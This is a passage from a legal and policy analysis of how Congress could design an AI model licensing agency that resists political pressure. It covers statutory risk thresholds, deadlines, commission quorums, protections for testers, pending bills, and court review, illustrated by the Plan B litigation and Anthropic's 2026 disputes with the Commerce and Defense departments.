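Congress can't stop a president from dismissing the head of an AI licensing agency, but it can make getting a particular decision out of the agency slower, more public and more awkward. The statute can settle in advance what counts as a dangerous model, how long officials may take, how many of them must agree, and what they must publish. Most of these tools survive *Slaughter*. They make licensing slower or less flexible, and some would give a determined president a new way to influence it.

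### Writing the limit into the law

The most direct way to limit a director's discretion is to put a numerical limit in the statute. Congress could, for example, require the agency to refuse any model that produces a working attack on a power network in more than 1% of attempts. The agency would then have to refuse a model that succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts, and a director who licensed it anyway would be breaking the law. A numerical limit would also avoid the kind of open-ended mandate that Justice Gorsuch wants the courts to police.

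Congress tried this with food in 1958, when it banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, a rule known as the Delaney Clause. The clause left officials almost no room for politics or for sensible exceptions. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they found tiny amounts of pesticides in processed food that had seemed free of them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to excuse negligible risks, but a federal appeals court held in 1992 that the clause allowed no exceptions, and in 1996 Congress had to exempt pesticide residues. As recently as January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for the dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

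A limit for AI would also have to allow for chance. If the law permits at most 2 successes in 200 attempts, a model whose true success rate is 2%, twice the limit, will still pass nearly a quarter of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will fail about 8% of the time. So Congress would also have to fix the number of attempts and the testers' skill level, and those details would go out of date first.

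The bills now before Congress use a number for a different purpose, to decide which models the law covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Computing power is easy to count, but Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

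The FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse. Under the bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, a Commerce official must review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but may only raise it. That makes sense if ordinary models pass 10²⁶ and prove harmless, but if a smaller model proved dangerous, the official could not bring it under the law without a new act of Congress.

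Congress could instead have the agency compare each model with those already on sale, and refuse a license only if the new one would give attackers much more help. Judging by Anthropic's evidence about rival models, Fable 5 would probably have passed. A relative limit never goes out of date, but it can let the danger grow in small steps, since ten models in a row might each be only slightly more dangerous than the last. A better compromise is probably to describe the unacceptable harm in the statute and let the agency raise or lower the numerical limits by rule. The White House would influence those limits through its review of draft rules, but any change would apply to every company.

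### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

Officials can quietly refuse a license by never deciding on the application, unless the statute sets a deadline. Congress would then also have to specify what happens if they miss it.

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the manufacturer's application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A reviewer whose boss wanted the drug sold could have let it through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval ever since.

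The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve new gas pipelines, but changes to electricity rates take effect after 60 days unless it acts. In February 2017 its chairman, whom President Trump had just demoted, resigned and left the commission with two members, one short of a quorum. New pipelines had to wait for approval until the Senate confirmed more members that August. Rate changes would still have taken effect automatically, so in their last days with a quorum the commissioners gave staff temporary power to suspend them. In 2021 four commissioners split evenly over a new rule for the country's largest electricity market, and the rule took effect without a majority. A 2018 law required each of them to explain their position in writing.

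If the agency can do its job, refusal is the safer default for a frontier model when the licensing deadline passes. But if a president had cut the laboratory from sixty people to ten, the staff would not have time to test every model, so default refusal would hold back harmless models and default approval would release dangerous ones. A deadline therefore needs a guaranteed budget for testing, or most applications will be decided by default.

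### Making an override visible

If Congress required the director to follow the testers, the testers would in effect make the licensing decisions and would lose much of their constitutional case for protection from removal. Congress can, however, require the director to make any disagreement with them public.

A 2007 law already does something like this for drugs. When the FDA approves a new drug, it must publish the reviewers' conclusions, including any disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. The duty covers only approvals, so it did not require the FDA to publish Tracy Beth Høeg's objections while she was holding up Tzield. An AI statute should also cover refusals and suspensions, since the contested decision in June 2026 was to stop a model.

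Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must explain any important difference between a proposed air quality standard and the recommendations of its scientific advisory committee. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent back the agency's limit on fine soot, partly because the EPA had not adequately explained why it was looser than the committee wanted. But the requirement depends on having a committee that makes recommendations, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member.

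Published findings would not reveal the White House aide's phone call. Congress could therefore require the agency to release, with each decision, a log of its contacts with the White House about the application, listing who called and what they wanted. Congress went further for taxes in 1998, making it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. The ban's weakness is enforcement, because the prosecutors also work for the president.

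A log works best when contacts are rare. If CAISI's testers speak to the White House every day, as they might under the informal reporting line that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described, the log will fill with routine entries, and important ones will be hard to find. Congress would have to forbid that reporting line as well, at least while an application is pending.

Congress could also require the president to give reasons for a dismissal. The president must already give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without doing either. A district judge later held that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and fire them again.

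### Firing two of five commissioners

Quorum and voting rules do more to insulate licensing decisions. Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission with no more than three members from one party, and requires four members to be present and four votes to grant, refuse or suspend a license. The president wants a license for the model with 4 working attacks in 200 attempts, and the three members from the president's party are ready to grant it. Both minority members vote no, so the commission cannot grant the license.

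The president fires them both, as *Slaughter* allows. The three remaining members are friendly to the president but are one vote short of the number needed to lawfully decide anything, so the president has disabled the commission without gaining control of it.

What the president gains depends on the default. Assume a 60-day deadline:

| After the firings | Undecided counts as refused | Undecided counts as approved |
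|---|---|---|
| New model from a favored company | Stays off the market | Goes on sale after 60 days |
| New model from a rival | Stays off the market | Goes on sale after 60 days |
| Licensed model with a newly found flaw | Stays on sale | Stays on sale |

If an undecided application counts as refused, firing the minority doesn't help the president favor one company, because that company is stuck along with everyone else and the president has to find a replacement the Senate will confirm. But a president who wanted to freeze the whole industry could do it in an afternoon without stating a reason. If an undecided application counts as approved, the favored model is released along with every other model, so two dismissals amount to repealing the licensing law. Neither default lets the president use the vacancies to approve one company's model and block another's, which is the abuse that worries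 Wilf-Townsend most.

The flawed model in the last row needs its own rule, because a commission without a quorum can't suspend a license, even if a competitor proves that the model's safeguards don't work. The Securities and Exchange Commission lets a single commissioner act on urgent matters. An AI commission could do the same, as long as the order expired within a few weeks unless a full vote confirmed it. Without a quorum, nobody could confirm the order, so a dangerous model might return to the market. But an indefinite suspension would give one commissioner the power that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Fable 5.

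Congress could also let the testing laboratory's results determine whether a model gets a license when vacancies leave the commission unable to act. This would remove most of the incentive to fire commissioners. But the testers would then be exercising executive power, and a challenger could argue that they must be properly appointed as officers and removable by the president.

Statutory quorums matter because agencies that set their own tend to choose lenient ones. The FTC's quorum is a majority of the members in office, so it kept operating with only two. At the Federal Election Commission, Congress requires four votes out of six for most important decisions. That agency lost its quorum in May 2025 and could no longer penalize anyone, which benefited people under investigation.

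An agency can also lose a strict quorum without any presidential plot. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. Under refusal by default, a comparable gap at an AI commission would keep every new frontier model off the American market for five years. Two commissioners who opposed AI altogether could also block every new model under a four-vote rule, either by voting no or by resigning.

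### Who may fill an empty seat?

A president who could install temporary members would quickly get around the quorum requirement. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the president name acting officials to most posts that need Senate confirmation, usually for up to 210 days and for longer while a nomination is pending. But it excludes members of multi-member boards that govern an independent agency. In 2025 the White House emptied the board of the Inter-American Foundation, a small aid agency, and named an acting member anyway, claiming that the Constitution gave the president that power. A district judge ruled that it did not.

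The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets the president fill many vacant posts with acting officials, but it excludes members of multimember commissions that govern independent agencies. An AI commission inside the Commerce Department might not qualify for that exclusion, because it would not govern one. Congress excluded FERC, which sits inside the Energy Department, by naming it in the act, and an AI statute should name its commission there too. The statute could not prevent recess appointments, which the Constitution allows, but the Supreme Court held in 2014 that a Senate recess of less than ten days is presumptively too short for one.

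The party limit is weaker than it seems. The president must fill the two empty seats with people from outside the president's party, but can choose independents who agree with the president about everything. By custom, the other party's Senate leader suggests names. Congress could write this custom into the statute as a list of recommended candidates, though the president would have to be free to ignore the list. The main check on the president's choices is the Senate's vote, which is a weak check when the president's party holds the majority.

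Acting officials, like those now running the FDA and CAISI, are a bigger problem at an agency with a single director because it has no quorum requirement. Congress could provide that the deputy for testing, a career scientist, automatically takes over when the director leaves. It tried something similar at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute makes the deputy director the acting director. When the director left in 2017, Trump used the Vacancies Act to install his budget director instead, and a district judge refused to stop him because the bureau's statute had not clearly displaced the Vacancies Act. An AI statute would have to displace it expressly.

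Congress can also set qualifications for an agency's head. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of FEMA to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. In 2025 the administration put a man without emergency management experience in charge as "senior official performing the duties of the administrator." The House Science Committee (2026) bill to establish CAISI in law would require only that its director have the experience and qualifications to carry out the center's work, as judged by the Commerce Secretary.

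The *Perkins* rule covers inferior officers appointed by a department head, not a director appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, so Congress has to choose between a confirmation hearing, where senators can extract promises such as publishing every test, and a chance of for-cause protection. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that certain health advisers were inferior officers partly because the health secretary could remove them at will and review their decisions. To remain an inferior officer, a laboratory head with for-cause protection would therefore need a secretary with real power to overrule the findings.

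I would choose a Senate confirmation hearing for the official who grants licenses, since that official will be making value judgments anyway. For the head of the laboratory, appointment by the secretary with *Perkins* protection against removal is probably better.

### The testers' jobs

Ordinary civil servants have stronger protection against dismissal than any commissioner. An agency must normally give them notice, state a reason connected with their work or conduct, and hear their reply before dismissing them, and they can appeal. These rules should protect a tester who reports an unwelcome result.

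The executive branch can remove that protection by reclassifying the job. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category for career employees in posts that influence policy. Biden abolished it, and in January 2025 Trump revived it as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, finished the regulation in February 2026 after estimating that it would cover about 50,000 positions, or 2% of the federal workforce. Employees in the category keep their career status but lose the right to notice, a reply and an appeal. The agency argues that elected leaders need to be able to dismiss career staff who obstruct their policies, and it forbids loyalty tests.

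That argument has some force for officials who write policy but little for someone who counts how many cyberattacks a model produces. However, the president decides which positions move.

A statutory phrase about posts of a policy-making "character" defines the category, so Congress can settle in one sentence whether it covers model testers. The licensing law could declare that no position whose main duty is testing models has that character, and that nobody may move such a position out of the ordinary civil service without the employee's written consent.

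A new laboratory would also be vulnerable because its entire staff would be on probation at once. New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one year, during which an agency can dismiss them easily. Under an April 2025 executive order, they now also lose their jobs at the end of that period unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. A director could therefore remove a laboratory's first testers by not certifying them. Congress could waive probation for these employees or count their experience at CAISI, a university or a testing company toward it.

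These protections don't stop the administration from abolishing positions in a layoff, as long as it follows the procedure. They may also make it hard for a laboratory to dismiss vindictive or incompetent testers, and skills in this field become outdated quickly. Fixed four-year appointments with for-cause protection would be a reasonable compromise, though an administration could let a critic's appointment expire.

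### Which of these rules might the courts strike down?

Quorum and supermajority rules look safest, because they govern how a commission acts and leave the president free to fire its members. The government could argue that such a rule penalizes the president for using a constitutional power if two dismissals would shut down the commission. That argument seems weak to me, since Congress did not have to create the licensing power, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

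A party-balance requirement is more open to constitutional challenge because it narrows the president's choice of nominees. George W. Bush objected to the FEMA qualifications on similar grounds when he signed them into law. When the Federal Election Commission's party limit was challenged, a federal appeals court avoided the question in 1993 because nobody could show that the president would have chosen differently without the limit. After *Slaughter*, a president might nominate a fourth member from the same party and see whether the Senate objects.

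A ban on White House contacts would be harder to defend than a requirement to log them. In 1993 another appeals court held that the ordinary ban on private lobbying in formal hearings applied to the president and White House staff, in a case about pressure on a committee that could exempt timber cutting from the Endangered Species Act. But if the director of an AI agency is merely the president's deputy, as Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning implies, a president can argue that Congress may not forbid them to talk. Requiring a log would still let them talk, though the White House might claim executive privilege over its contents.

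Congress can't insulate licensing from political control by voting on each license. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision, so Congress would have to pass a law each time, and the president could veto it.

Courts usually cut out an invalid clause and keep the rest of a statute, so Congress should also specify what happens if a court strikes down part of the licensing law. The 1985 budget law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* contained a fallback procedure in case the courts rejected the comptroller general's role, and the justices applied it. An AI statute could provide that if a court strikes down the quorum or the party limit, the commission keeps its testing and reporting duties but loses the power to refuse licenses. However, this would give developers a strong incentive to challenge those rules.

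### What the current bills would do

No bill now in Congress would require developers to get a license or any other government permission before releasing a frontier model.

The Great American AI Act draft came out on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump's executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish plans for handling catastrophic risk and face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Private verification organizations would audit them. The Commerce Secretary could write rules setting minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The secretary would also appoint CAISI's director, a provision that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*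 (2026) traces to an older bipartisan bill. The draft would therefore concentrate the government's powers in one cabinet member and include almost none of the procedural tools.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after the Fable 5 ban, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, describes it as a law about transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting. It uses the word "license" for the verification organizations. The provision closest to a license for developers is a registration rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a fee, but the government has no power to reject a properly completed statement.

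The FRONTIER Act gives most of its regulatory work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints without a Senate vote, a fixed term or any protection from dismissal. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules on verification organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but nothing takes effect by default if the deadline is missed. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take clients, so an administration that disliked outside verification could prevent it by never licensing a verifier. The Under Secretary can also order extra assessments of the largest developers at any time, and could use repeated assessments to harass a company.

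Publication works better because the developers, not the government, must publish each verifier's report within 30 days, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. An administration therefore can't suppress a report as easily as it paused CAISI's, though it settles disputes about whether a developer has redacted too much.

The act's most careful procedures apply to emergencies. The Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a present danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary can start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and if the secretary skips that step, he must explain why in writing. Congress must receive a copy of the order and its basis within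 three days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must disclose the evidence and bears the burden of proof. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new written finding.

The Fable 5 ban lasted 18 days, so a provisional order under the act could have covered all of it. Lutnick would have had to identify the danger, state his reasons and say what would end the ban, all of which Anthropic says his letter lacked. He would not have needed a technical assessment. Even for a final order, the secretary must prepare one only if the department has published relevant methods, which gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any. The act also requires him to consult the Under Secretary but lets him ignore the advice, and it does not require a log of White House contacts.

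One clause would bind the president directly by making the emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the act's best protection against a repeat of June 2026, but it depends on the reason the official gives. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Another secretary could describe the same worry as an export problem and argue that the clause did not apply, and a court would have to decide what the real reason was. Congress could close most of that gap by extending the clause to any order that stops a model's general release, whatever the stated reason.

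On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. The updated version would put a Commerce office under a Senate-confirmed official, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and allow corrective orders. Unless a lottery assigned the evaluators, an official could send the harshest one to a company the president dislikes. Corrective orders would let the government demand changes without declaring an emergency, and the official with the power to issue them would serve at will. These orders still wouldn't amount to licensing, because they would come after the developer had acted.

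The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on the same day as Trahan's summary. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors promise due process and would let states go further. Their announcement does not name the official who would hold the emergency power. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, so people can still ask for the bill to include a contact log or published test results.

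Any such bill also needs the signature of the president it would constrain, or two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londono expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress toward light regulation. Rules about procedure may be easier to get past a president than new burdens on industry, particularly if they take effect later. Congress could have the quorum, the contact log and the limits on emergency orders take effect on January 20, 2029, when a new president takes office. Neither party knows yet who that will be, so both have some reason to want the limits.

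## Can courts reverse a politically driven licensing decision?

Federal judges hold office for life and the president can't dismiss them, so a developer that lost a license for political reasons could take its case to officials whom *Slaughter* does not affect. It would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how most federal agencies make decisions and how courts review those decisions.

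### What a judge would check

A judge reviewing a refused license would ask whether the agency had followed the required procedure, stayed within its legal powers and given reasons that fit the evidence. She would not decide for herself whether the model was safe. The check on reasons is called the "arbitrary and capricious" test. The leading case dates from 1983, after the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held that an agency breaks the law if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It ruled against the administration because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone.

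Judges normally look only at the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. Suppose the testers at the imaginary agency report 4 working attacks in 200 attempts and conclude that an amateur could not have produced them, and the director refuses the license anyway. The report would be in the record, and the director's lawyers could not defend the refusal with reasons devised later. The director may disagree with the testers but has to explain why.

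Judges can also reject a decision if the official reason isn't the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross from adding a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The justices accepted, however, that an administration's political priorities may influence a decision, and that this alone is not grounds to overturn it. So a developer could not win just by proving that a White House aide had phoned the director. It would have to show that the official reason was contrived, which is hard without internal emails.

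If the agency never decides, a developer can ask a court to order a decision, but judges give agencies a lot of time. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to answer a petition it had ignored for six years. Judges enforce a fixed deadline in a statute much more readily.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. This gives a licensing statute some protection from politics. Under the executive order of February 2025, the attorney general's reading of "unreasonable risk" binds the director but not the courts. Congress can still leave a question to an agency's judgment, though, and the justices gave "reasonable" as an example of a word that does so.

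*Loper Bright* changes little for technical findings, because the APA itself requires judges to defer to agencies on facts. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Deciding whether 4 attacks in 200 mean that an amateur could black out a city requires such a prediction. Wilf-Townsend expects that officials will often find it easy to make "an essentially unreviewable assertion" that a model is unfit for release, because they can point to technical details or confidentiality.

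Even a developer that wins in court usually gets a new decision instead of a license. The court sends the case back to the agency, which may refuse again with better reasons.

### The Plan B case

The best American example of a court reversing a safety agency's politically driven decision is the case of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive that the FDA approved for prescription use in 1999. In December 2003 the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let women of all ages buy it without a prescription, but the FDA did not allow it. Women's health advocates sued in January 2005. Four years later Edward Korman, a federal judge in Brooklyn, found that the FDA had bowed to pressure from George W. Bush's White House. He ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the drug without a prescription and to reconsider the remaining restrictions. He did not rule on those himself because Congress had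 given that decision to the FDA and President Obama had nominated new leaders there.

The FDA took almost three more years. On December 7, 2011, Commissioner Margaret Hamburg announced that she agreed with her scientists that the one-pill version was safe and effective without a prescription for all females of childbearing age. But Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius had ordered her to refuse approval, and President Obama backed Sebelius. Five days later the FDA also rejected the advocates' petition, which covered the whole group of drugs.

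In April 2013 Korman, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, rejected Sebelius's explanation sentence by sentence. Sebelius had objected that the manufacturer's studies did not cover girls of every age, but the FDA had told the company it need not supply that data. She had cited differences in thinking and behavior between older and younger girls, but an FDA official had already explained that these affect whether a girl makes good decisions about sex, not whether she can follow the instructions on the box. She had also pointed out that some girls can become pregnant at 11, but she did not name any harm the drug would do them. Korman noted that fewer than 3% of girls under 13 are sexually active, and that the FDA allowed open sale of painkillers and cough medicines that can be far more dangerous. Sebelius also never explained why girls of 13 to 16 should need a prescription.

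This time the judge ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions within 30 days. The government appealed and asked him to suspend the order. *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that he refused and accused the government of a "filibuster" by appeal. In June the administration gave up, and the FDA approved the one-pill version for sale to everyone.

The advocates won because Hamburg had published her disagreement and Sebelius had departed without explanation from decades of consistent FDA practice. An AI agency would have no such practice in its early years. Korman ruled 16 months after Sebelius's order, and open sale began more than eight years after the first lawsuit. The delay did not make the pill obsolete, as it would have a frontier model.

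One of Korman's arguments is also weaker under current law. He thought Sebelius's intervention was suspicious in itself and called her motive "obviously political." After the census case, a political motive alone is not enough to overturn a decision, and after *Slaughter* a president can argue that senior officials are supposed to follow his policy. But Korman also wrote that her reasons would fail even if a judge ignored her motive. That part of his ruling would still work against an AI director who had reversed the testers on flimsy grounds.

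### Why the Fable 5 ban was hard to challenge

Anthropic could not have used most of these arguments in June 2026, because Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts export control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559 and 701 through 706 of title 5 of the US Code, which form the core of the APA. Section 553 requires public notice and comment for most new rules, section 558 restricts sanctions and the withdrawal of licenses, and sections 701 through 706 let courts review agency actions. Section 706 contains both the arbitrary and capricious test and the instruction on which the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright*.

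Both of the section's exceptions concern hearings on penalties. If Anthropic had ignored the letter and the department had tried to fine it, the company could have demanded a hearing. But Lutnick had also threatened criminal penalties, and few companies would risk prosecution to get a hearing.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 also had this exemption, and it was the only major export control statute that did, according to a National Academies Press book. The exemption made some sense when officials mostly used the law to stop particular shipments to foreign buyers. It is much harder to justify when officials can use one letter to take a product away from every customer in the United States.

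Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite the exemption. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls still had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic says Lutnick's letter contained no specifics, so the company could have made a similar claim. Winning would have given it an explanation and a chance to respond, but not necessarily its models back.

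Anthropic could also have argued that Lutnick had no power over remote access to software. Where the APA does not apply, a company must show that an official plainly exceeded the statute, usually by violating a specific prohibition in it. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. Anthropic would have had trouble meeting that standard, because the 2018 act does not specifically forbid controls on remote access. A company could instead argue that an official who exceeds a statute violates the separation of powers, but three panels of the D.C. Circuit narrowed that argument within two months, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

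Any lawsuit would also have had to move quickly. Lutnick lifted the ban a week after the customer sued on June 23, and courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over. The APA doesn't allow damages, so a company can't recover lost sales under ordinary review.

Congress could fix most of this with one sentence saying that the export exemption does not cover orders that stop a model's general release. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review to be available regardless of which legal authority an official uses. A right to sue under an AI licensing law would be of little use if the commerce secretary could still act under export law.

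### Two courts and one company

Even when courts can review a decision, they often defer to the executive on national security. How much they defer depends heavily on the judges and the statute, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued twice on March 9. It filed one challenge in an ordinary trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, where the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires such cases to start (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply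 Chain Risk Determination*).

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and issued her final decision on August 27. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from its intelligence chief. The officials also skipped the required discussion of milder measures, such as buying from another supplier.

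The government also changed its reasons during the lawsuit. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After the company explained that it had no access to models installed on military systems, the government argued instead that a future update might contain sabotage. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and did not fit the statute, which covers sabotage by "an adversary". She canceled the designation and barred the agencies from reviving it, though the Pentagon remains free to buy its AI elsewhere.

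The D.C. Circuit saw the same dispute differently and in April refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control over how the military gets vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that an unpredictable model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no sign of malice by the company and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

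The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference between this ruling and Lin's, since the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. But the courts also interpreted nearly the same facts differently, with Lin seeing a normal dispute over contract terms and the D.C. Circuit majority seeing a risk that the Pentagon was entitled to weigh for itself.

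*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the best short defense of the government. Thayer, who works at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, agrees with Lin that the words "national security" can't end judicial review. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI wants to control lawful uses of it. That uncertainty would be a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's own lawyers conceded that this attempt had no basis in the statute.

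On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the California ruling protects Anthropic from one designation, while the other remains in force.

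A licensing case might go better for a developer than the Washington case did, because judges are especially reluctant to tell the military what to buy, whereas a refused license stops sales to everyone else. But Trump and Hegseth made Anthropic's case much easier by announcing their hostility in public. An administration that said nothing and prepared a longer memo would give a judge fewer grounds for reversing its decision.

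Congress should also state explicitly that a court may suspend a licensing decision while it hears a challenge. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the Justice Department argued the court had no such power under the 2018 act because the statute does not mention it. The judges avoided the question, according to the article. Even on an expedited schedule, the case took 200 days to decide. Lin's order, issued after 17 days, helped Anthropic far more than a perfect judgment in September would have.

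### Could a judge decide on the license itself?

Congress could try to go beyond judicial review and give a court the final say on whether to suspend a license, but the Constitution limits how it may do so. Under the Radio Act of 1927, a station could appeal a Federal Radio Commission decision to a court in Washington, which could take new evidence and issue whatever decision it thought just. General Electric's station WGY appealed when the commission cut its hours, and the court ordered the commission to restore the hours. In *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930), the Supreme Court refused to hear the commission's appeal. It held that Congress had made the lower court "a superior and revising agency", and that the Supreme Court, as a true court, could not take part in administrative work.

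Congress could give that court such work only because Congress governs the District of Columbia and could assign local duties to its judges. Ordinary federal courts may decide only legal disputes. Within weeks, Congress changed the radio law so that judges reviewed legal questions and checked whether evidence supported the commission's findings. The Supreme Court accepted the new version in 1933.

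A law that told judges to grant licenses "in the public interest" would have the same flaw as the 1927 act. But Congress can have the question decided in a lawsuit. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the government can sue to take an imminently dangerous product off the market, and a judge decides whether it meets the legal definition. Patent law goes further. If the patent office refuses an application, the inventor can bring new evidence to a trial court, which can find that the inventor is entitled to the patent. The more exactly Congress defines a dangerous model, the more a dispute over a suspension looks like a normal trial.

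For a frontier model, the official could suspend the license for a few weeks but would have to go to court and prove the danger before the suspension expired. The Supreme Court set a somewhat similar rule for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court to stop it, and must bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher use this line of cases to argue that an AI licensing law should have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judges, in case courts come to treat the output of AI models as protected speech. They think model weights probably are not protected, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on this.

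Under this design, Lutnick would have needed to show a judge more than one jailbreak report. But a judge with no technical training would have only a few weeks to weigh evidence that may be classified, with each side's experts contradicting the other's. An independent verification organization could test the model for the court, but it would need access and time. Giving courts the final say makes more sense for models that a company runs on its own servers than for published weights, which nobody can recall after a mistaken ruling. A refusal to license the release of weights should probably stand until the company wins its appeal.

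### Do lawsuits make licensing more credible?

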